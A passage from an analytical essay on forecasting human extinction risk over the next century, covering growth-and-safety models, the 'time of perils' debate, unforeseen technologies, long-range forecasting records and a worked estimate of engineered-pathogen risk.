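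In the long run the hazard declines by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. The settings imply a risk of roughly 13% or 14% over the next hundred years, compared with 9.5% at a constant rate, because the hazard rises first and then falls slowly. Even a forecaster who fully accepted this model would therefore have to raise an estimate for the century that assumed technology stays fixed.

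### The assumptions that decide the result

The hazard falls far enough for long-term survival only if extra consumption loses its value quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a number, γ, to measure how quickly it does. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, so people become ever more willing to give up consumption for safety. At 1, the hazard still falls, but so slowly that the yearly risks add up without limit and catastrophe is certain eventually. Below 1, the hazard settles at a fixed level above zero. Macroeconomists commonly estimate γ at between 1 and 2, but they base this on choices about saving, work and ordinary risks, not extinction.

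Safety spending must also be effective enough. If α were as large as β, people could not reduce the hazard even by putting every gain from new technology into safety. In a 2020 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly. A commenter on Thorstad's essay *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggested, without checking formally, that the draft's optimistic results depend mainly on assuming that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast.

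The assumption most open to doubt is that governments choose the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that the actual response to existential risk is far from the best one, even by the standards of people who discount the future at conventional rates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of technology. In this example, humanity has some chance of surviving forever if technology grows slowly, but catastrophe becomes certain if it grows faster than the safety measures can offset.

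AI could break the link between wealth and safety in another way. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers a case in which people fix a powerful AI system's values before anyone realises that rising consumption is increasing the danger. The system might then underestimate the risk, and nobody would take the precautions that would otherwise reduce it.

### Faster growth and the hundred-year limit

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, humanity has to pass through each level once, and moving faster means spending less time at the dangerous ones. Stopping is the worst choice in this model. If progress stopped at a level where the risk was 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of surviving five thousand.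 In the abstract of a later version (2025), they write that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result concerns whether a catastrophe *ever* happens, whereas published estimates usually stop after about a hundred years. In their illustration, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten dangerous years. But the hundred-year window then includes ten extra years at the far end, when the hazard is still above 0.1%, so the risk over the century hardly changes. If the hazard were rising throughout, the leap would make the century more dangerous. They acknowledge in their 2025 slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

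So their argument for growth doesn't justify lowering an estimate for 2100, because the next hundred years could be the worst in history even if the argument is correct.

### Thorstad's doubts that the danger will pass

Many people who think existential risk is high today also expect it to fall if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Carl Sagan called such a period of high risk a "time of perils". Thorstad doubts that anyone has given enough evidence that the risk will fall, and he explains in *High risk, low reward* why this matters so much to longtermists. If the risk were 20% in every century, humanity could expect to survive only about four more centuries on average, so preventing a catastrophe now would not secure an enormous future. At 0.1% a century, it could expect to survive nearly a thousand centuries. People who believe that risk is high today and that humanity could still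 have an enormous future therefore need the risk to drop.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, separates the strong form of the hypothesis into several claims: the risk this century is perhaps 10% to 20%, it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and it will then stay low, without exception, for something like a million or a billion years. He thinks it far from obvious that these claims together deserve even a 1% probability.

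Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer their model partly as an answer, since it gives an economic reason for risk to fall. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft of the model, and they believe the current version withstands his criticism. However, their illustration supports only a mild version of the hypothesis. At a decline of 0.4% a year, the hazard takes more than 2,000 years to fall by a factor of 10,000. Faster growth would shorten this, but their central settings don't produce the drop "in a few short centuries" that Thorstad questions.

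The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies to Thorstad that longtermists don't need the hypothesis to be likely, because even a 1% chance of an enormous future gives protecting it a very large expected value. Thorstad answers that such a strong claim needs evidence before it deserves even a 1% probability. Whoever is right, the reply doesn't help to estimate extinction risk, because a 1% chance that the hazard drops to zero tomorrow would lower a 9.5% estimate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

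Most of Thorstad's doubts concern the very long run, and an estimate for one century requires a much weaker assumption than the strong hypothesis. A forecaster could expect better vaccines to halve the risk of pandemics by 2080 without believing anything about the next million years. She should still answer his question about evidence, and she can do so by pointing to particular defences and the people likely to pay for them. That is a better reason for lowering the later rates than a general belief that dangerous periods end.

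### Why the order of inventions matters

The same inventions can produce very different risks over a century depending on which come first, even if protection and danger cancel exactly by the end. In this example, the annual risk of extinction again starts at 0.1%. If weapons double it every 25 years for fifty years, and defences then halve it every 25 years for another fifty, it climbs to 0.4% and returns to 0.1%. The probability of extinction over the century is then 19%. If the defences come first, the annual risk falls to 0.025% before returning to 0.1%, and the probability over the century is 5%.

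Bostrom concluded from this in 2002 that people should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He called this differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly suggests that people could spend a larger share of resources on safety without changing the rate of growth.

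The policy is hard to carry out for dual-use technologies, since a better model of how viruses bind to cells helps both defenders and attackers. It works best where the protective use is easy to separate from the harmful one, as with far-UVC lamps or stockpiled masks. It also requires some idea of which dangers are coming. Funders can prioritise a vaccine against a known type of weapon, but against dangers nobody has described they can only favour general defences.

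Whether moving faster is safer also depends on where the danger comes from. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in some condition. For example, while two countries keep missiles on alert, every year brings another chance of a false alarm, so ending the alert sooner reduces the total risk. A transition risk comes from making a change, such as switching on the first AI system that can plan better than people. Hurrying may not reduce this risk, because it doesn't simply depend on how long the change takes.

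Suppose each major experiment carries a 0.1% risk of extinction, no matter when people run it. A hundred experiments then carry a combined risk of 9.5%, whether they take ten years or a hundred. But if people work faster and run two hundred experiments in the century, the risk for the century rises to 18%.

Running several experiments at once may also be more dangerous than running them in turn, because people have less time to learn from each, but guarding against them together can be cheaper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that one wastewater-monitoring system can protect against accidents in many laboratories, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. They find that speed could raise or lower transition risk. In the later version of their paper, as quoted in 2PM's business commentary *Strategy* (2026), they conclude that the safest growth rate may then have an upper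 limit but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

This question becomes urgent if AI greatly speeds up research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that this doesn't require AI systems that keep improving their own software. In their summary, they say they expect very rapid progress once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if computing power stops growing soon and algorithms improve more slowly.

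If all the danger were state risk at a constant 0.1% a year, making that century of progress in ten years would cut the risk from 9.5% to about 1%. If it were all transition risk, the risk would still be 9.5%, but concentrated in those ten years. Either way, about ninety years of the forecast period would remain, and people would enter them with technology the forecaster might not have expected until the 2120s.

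Defences may not speed up as much as invention does, because trials and production took most of the time even for the Covid vaccines. Suppose a new danger adds a 0.4% risk of extinction each year until a defence is in place, and that people need ten years to invent the defence and ten to install it. The total risk over those 20 years is 7.7%. If AI makes invention ten times faster but installation still takes ten years, the wait falls to 11 years and the risk to 4.3%. But if the faster pace also brings a second danger of the same size into the century, the combined risk is 8.4%, slightly more than the original 7.7%.

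## Whether anyone can put a probability on a technology nobody has described

To estimate how an invention would change the risk of extinction, a forecaster needs some idea of how large its effect will be and when it will arrive. She can make rough guesses for far-UVC lamps or mirror bacteria, because people have described them. For an invention nobody has thought of yet, she has no description, cost or test result to start from.

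The usual rules of probability start from a complete list of possible outcomes. For a six-sided die, the probabilities of the faces add up to 1, and someone who suspects the die is loaded can shift probability from one face to another as she watches it roll. But if the die might also have faces she has never seen, these rules don't determine how much probability she should reserve for them.

A forecaster can answer "Will humanity be extinct by 2126?" without listing every possible cause, because yes and no cover all the outcomes. An incomplete list is a problem only if she builds her answer from separate causes. She can therefore always give a number without contradicting herself, but she may have no good reason to say 1% rather than 0.01%.

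### A catch-all entry

Writing in 1970 about how scientists choose between rival theories, the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony included a "catch-all" hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has proposed. If three known theories get 50%, 30% and 10%, the catch-all gets the remaining 10%. Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers is the catch-all in his table of risks.

Forecasters can learn little about a catch-all from evidence. To update a hypothesis, we need to know how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Someone who thinks nuclear deterrence is fragile should expect more near misses than someone who thinks it is robust, so the record of near misses helps us choose between the two views. But if a technology nobody has imagined is going to kill everyone in 2080, what we see today is probably much the same as if it isn't. The catch-all estimate therefore tends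 to stay close to the forecaster's first guess.

Knab (2018) argues in *Three Problems in Formal Epistemology* that searching for explanations nobody has thought of yet is consistent with Bayesianism, the view that people should hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. This answers the charge that combining the two is incoherent, but it doesn't determine how much probability a forecaster should reserve for unknown technologies, since 3% and 0.03% are equally consistent.

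In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson ask how people should change their beliefs when they become aware of a new possibility. One proposed rule, reverse Bayesianism, is that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. Under this rule, a forecaster who thought nuclear war twice as likely as a natural pandemic to end humanity should still think so after hearing about mirror life.

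Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He suspects an affair. Then somebody suggests that the two are planning his surprise party, which he had never considered. This should make him think an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship. Similarly, scientists who learned about nuclear winter in the 1980s had reason to raise their estimate of the risk from nuclear war relative to other hazards. So when somebody describes a new danger, a forecaster can't always move some probability out of the catch-all and leave everything else alone.

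They still think that people who know they have probably overlooked something can adjust their estimates for it. It is hard to justify an adjustment of any particular size.

### Counting past surprises

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much a list leaves out. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once. The Good–Turing method gives about a 2% chance (20 divided by 1,000) that the next butterfly will belong to a species new to her. This works because she has drawn many times from the same population. Dangerous technologies are too few and too different for this method, and none has yet caused an extinction.

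A forecaster can still count how often new dangers have appeared, which is a more modest version of Dickens's extrapolation. A list of dangers written in 1930 would have missed nuclear weapons, AI, engineered pandemics and mirror bacteria. If new dangers keep appearing at a rate of four a century, the chance of none in the next hundred years is exp(−4), or about 2%.

But she also needs to know how deadly the new dangers will be. If four arrive and each carries a 0.1% risk of extinction, the total is 0.4%. If each carries 3%, it is 11%. She can't tell from the count which is more likely. The count also depends on what she includes, since a list of feared dangers would contain some that proved unfounded, such as the worry that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A list of new defences since 1930 would be at least as long.

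### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Another approach is to ask how likely it is that the whole calculation is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed it for risks with tiny probabilities, using fears about the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. They point out that a report can only give the probability of a catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe, A the claim that the argument is sound, and ¬A the claim that it isn't. Then

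P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Her own probability of disaster should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

A 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill a patient.

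They split the soundness of an argument into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model built from it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. For fixed-technology estimates the model is usually the weak point. Take Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation for terrorism, which comes to about 0.014% over a century. A forecaster might be 99% sure of the arithmetic and 95% sure that deaths from attacks follow a power law, but only 85% sure that a curve fitted to past attacks will suit future weapons. Multiplying these gives about an 80% chance that the argument is sound. If she thinks the risk would be 1% otherwise, her estimate is

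0.8 × 0.014% + 0.2 × 1% ≈ 0.21%

This is 15 times the original figure, and about 95% of it comes from her guesses about what happens if the argument fails. The procedure is good at showing that a very low estimate deserves less trust than it seems to, but much worse at producing a replacement estimate.

Correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong can also lower an estimate. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their correction raises the probability only because they start from extremely small numbers. If an argument gives a 10% risk but has an even chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 2% if it were wrong, the corrected figure is 6%.

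A second argument can reduce the problem if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 20% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 4%. But if both assume that technology stays as it is, one new invention could defeat both.

### Ranges and conditional questions

Many forecasters prefer a range to a single number. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when the inputs to an AI estimate are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

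A range shows a forecaster's uncertainty better than a single number does, but she still has to average over it to get a probability of catastrophe. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 20%, that probability is about 7%, not the middle value of 1%. She also has to guess the ends of the range, and the risk from an undescribed technology could fall outside them.

Conditional questions are another way to break up the problem. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people and turned their answers into 75 questions about events that would change their minds about AI. Eight skilled forecasters then judged how much they would learn from the answer to each question. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular ones on forecasting platforms.

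Forecasters can ask about the effects of an invention even when they know too little to ask about the invention itself. One of the most informative questions was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual, which could happen through a weapon that no participant had imagined. Forecasters could also ask whether any new technology will let a small group kill a million people, or whether people will be able to stop any respiratory outbreak within a month.

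Even good conditional questions may resolve little of the disagreement between forecasters. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring AI sceptics and worried experts closer together. In one typical pair, the two forecasters were 22.7 percentage points apart. They expected the answer to one of the best questions, whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities in AI systems, to narrow the gap only to about 21.5 points. Much of the disagreement between the two groups was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping events by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

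### Whether unawareness rules out a best guess

All these procedures assume that forecasters can eventually settle on a number. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, doubts that they can, at least if they want to do the most good, counting effects on everyone, however distant. He uses "unawareness" to mean that such people can't conceive of many of the futures that matter. He proposes expressing the value of an action as a range that allows for those futures, and argues that the ranges are usually too wide to show which action is better.

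Suppose that funding a vaccine would lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points through effects we know about, and might lower or raise it by as much as 0.5 points through effects nobody has thought of. The overall effect could then be anything from a reduction of 0.51 points to an increase of 0.49 points. If we have no reason to favour any value in that range, we can't say whether the funding helps. DiGiovanni also doubts that we can assume the unknown effects cancel out.

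The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational people need precise probabilities. Suppose someone whose probability for an event is only "between 10% and 80%" is offered two bets. The first loses her $10 if the event happens and wins her $15 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse. If her probability were p, the first would be worth 15 − 25p dollars on average, which runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5 across her range. The second runs from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. She may therefore turn down each bet, even though taking both would guarantee her a gain of $5.

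A defender of probability ranges can reply that someone offered both bets should consider them together and take both. That works when she knows about both in advance, but people usually make decisions about research and weapons one at a time.

In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni restates his argument as three premises. The first is that we can justify preferring one action only if we in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would prefer it too. Another reply to him, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, points out that we might predict this preference without adding up the consequences ourselves. A patient can reasonably expect a specialist to recommend an operation without being able to follow the specialist's reasoning. However, the patient knows something about what specialists usually recommend, and we have no similar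 record for an idealised self who knows every future technology.

A forecaster estimating extinction risk over a century has to predict much less than DiGiovanni's altruists do, because she is considering only one event and a limited period. His argument still applies to the catch-all category for undescribed dangers. If 0.01% and 5% are equally defensible estimates for that category, a forecaster who publishes only their average leaves out the most important thing she knows about it, which is how far apart the defensible estimates are.

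### How well people forecast decades ahead

Forecasters might earn some trust if they had done well over long periods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected a small set of forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and the last results came in only in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the outcomes in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

Forecasters estimated the probability that each of about twenty countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered forty questions about whether borders would change or regions break away. Over 25 years, the event happened in 12% of the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases. Tetlock and his colleagues chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance.

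They scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other well-educated participants 0.057. The specialists' average error grew from about 0.02 for five-year forecasts to 0.05 for 25-year forecasts. On borders, specialists did no better than the others, averaging 0.097 against 0.092, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons.

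So some people can forecast some political events 25 years ahead. But the study was small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they had to answer in steps of ten percentage points. For an unlikely event they could choose only 0% or 10%, and 65% of all answers were 0%.

More importantly, the nuclear questions didn't require anyone to foresee an invention, because they were about which countries would acquire a weapon that had existed since 1945. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the specialists' forecasts might be predictable from a few questions, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme and felt its survival was threatened. Nobody in 1988 could have made a similar checklist for a technology that didn't exist.

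The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists' averages were 5% within 10 years, 11% within 25, 29% within 50 and 40% within 100. At a constant yearly risk, 11% over 25 years implies 37% over a century (1 − 0.89⁴), slightly below the specialists' 40%. They may have expected new weapons and defences to offset each other, or they may have carried the same risk forward. Either way, their long-run forecast looks very much like one that assumes fixed technology.

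### What the tournament's forecasters got wrong

The 2022 tournament is a more recent test, and some of its questions were about technology. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises them. The forecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would progress. The table shows the average probability they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

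| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

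In these two fields, the technology many people fear advanced faster than expected, while the technology meant to protect people advanced more slowly. If extinction risks followed the same pattern, estimates would tend to be too low. But two fields are a very small sample, and Covid vaccines arrived sooner than experts expected. AI that is better at mathematics can also help defenders.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or assuming that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. Their success is no reassurance about the next century, because a rule of assuming no change would be right nearly every year but wrong in the year a catastrophe happened.

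The institute also couldn't use the results to decide which long-run estimates to believe, because accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on the risks to 2100. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suggest that people more freely look for evidence that confirms their views when they're unlikely to be proved wrong.

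In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, who make new AI forecasts roughly every month. Such frequent forecasts should make it easier to see whether experts adjust when AI progress surprises them.

### Whether governments should use such numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should ignore such estimates. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can point to similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened. She can calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such theory covers technological progress and politics. Or she can ask people to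 trust her judgement because she has been right before.

They argue that even an excellent record can't show that a forecaster is good at judging tiny risks. If one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet on one standard scoring rule, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could expect to see, with 95% confidence, that the first scores better. On the rule Tetlock used, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, each would need to make about a trillion.

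Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object more broadly to studying existential risk one threat at a time and to basing decisions on probabilities multiplied by values. They would rather borrow methods from disaster-risk reduction and let more of the public decide which risks are worth taking.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a record. They also want governments to choose policies that help across a range of risk levels and to reject restrictions on AI development, because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting beneath their essay asked how they could be so sure what restrictions would do to the risk if nobody can estimate it. They partly answer this in a footnote, where they put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. But that principle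 is about who must justify a policy, and it gives no reason to think the risk is low.

Another reader raised a problem with any all-things-considered estimate. If we were sure to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the risk from asteroids would be close to zero. A government that cancelled its deflection programme because of this figure would bring the danger back. To decide whether to act, a government needs conditional estimates of the risk with and without the programme.

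Like Ord, defenders of rough numbers say that words such as "very unlikely" are too vague. Numbers can still be misunderstood. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, who called herself a techno-optimist while chairing the US Federal Trade Commission because she put the chance of doom from AI at only 15%. But numbers do make mistakes easier to find. One defender imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a hugely disruptive AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These estimates are inconsistent, which nobody could have spotted if the sceptic had said only "negligible". A 1% chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk is already 1 in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total.

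How precise an estimate needs to be depends on what a policy costs. Suppose governments count only the 8 billion people now alive and would spend $1 million to save each life. A $10 billion programme to monitor wastewater would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 in 800,000, which is plausible under most published estimates. A policy that cost the world $50 trillion would have to lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points. If that policy removed all the risk of extinction from AI this century, it would easily be worth its cost under the tournament experts' median estimate of 3%, but not under the superforecasters' 0.38%. Rough estimates can therefore support cheap precautions, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such estimates can't settle an argument about very expensive ones.

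### A worked estimate

A forecaster can make her assumptions easier to challenge by listing them separately. In this example, she estimates the risk of extinction from engineered organisms over the next hundred years. Only her starting figure comes from published calculations, and her other figures are illustrative guesses.

She starts with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's rates for terrorism and biological warfare, which come to about 0.02% over a century if nothing changes. She then allows for AI-assisted biology and cheaper gene synthesis. She is 80% confident that the historical pattern will hold but with five times as many attacks, which gives a risk of 0.1%. She gives a 20% chance that new weapons will be much deadlier than the historical record would imply, and puts the risk in that case at 1%. The weighted average is 0.28%. She adds mirror bacteria separately, with a 5% chance that somebody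 releases them and a 2% chance of extinction if so.

She expects faster vaccines, early detection and far-UVC light to halve the risk from ordinary engineered pathogens but to do little against mirror bacteria. She then cuts the remaining risk by a quarter to account for defences nobody has described. She notes that biologists have revealed about two new dangers in the past century, genetic engineering and mirror life. She assumes two more that nobody has described yet, each with a 0.1% risk after any defences.

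| Entry | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-technology figure | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| AI-assisted biology and cheaper synthesis | +0.26 points | 0.28% |
| Mirror bacteria | +0.10 points | 0.38% |
| Vaccines, detection and far-UVC light | −0.14 points | 0.24% |
| Catch-all: undescribed defences | −0.06 points | 0.18% |
| Catch-all: undescribed dangers | +0.20 points | 0.38% |

Her total of 0.38% lies between the tournament superforecasters' 0.01% and the biorisk experts' 1%. A critic can now identify the specific assumption they think is wrong. For example, if somebody designed the deadlier weapons to evade vaccines and detection, the described defences would help only in the milder case. They would remove 0.04 percentage points instead of 0.14, and her total would rise to about 0.46%.

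Someone who thinks she has underrated defences not yet described can change that entry too, though those defences could remove at most the 0.18% risk left from the dangers she has listed. If each new danger carried a 1% risk instead of 0.1%, her total would be about 2.2%, and nothing in the historical record would show that she was wrong.
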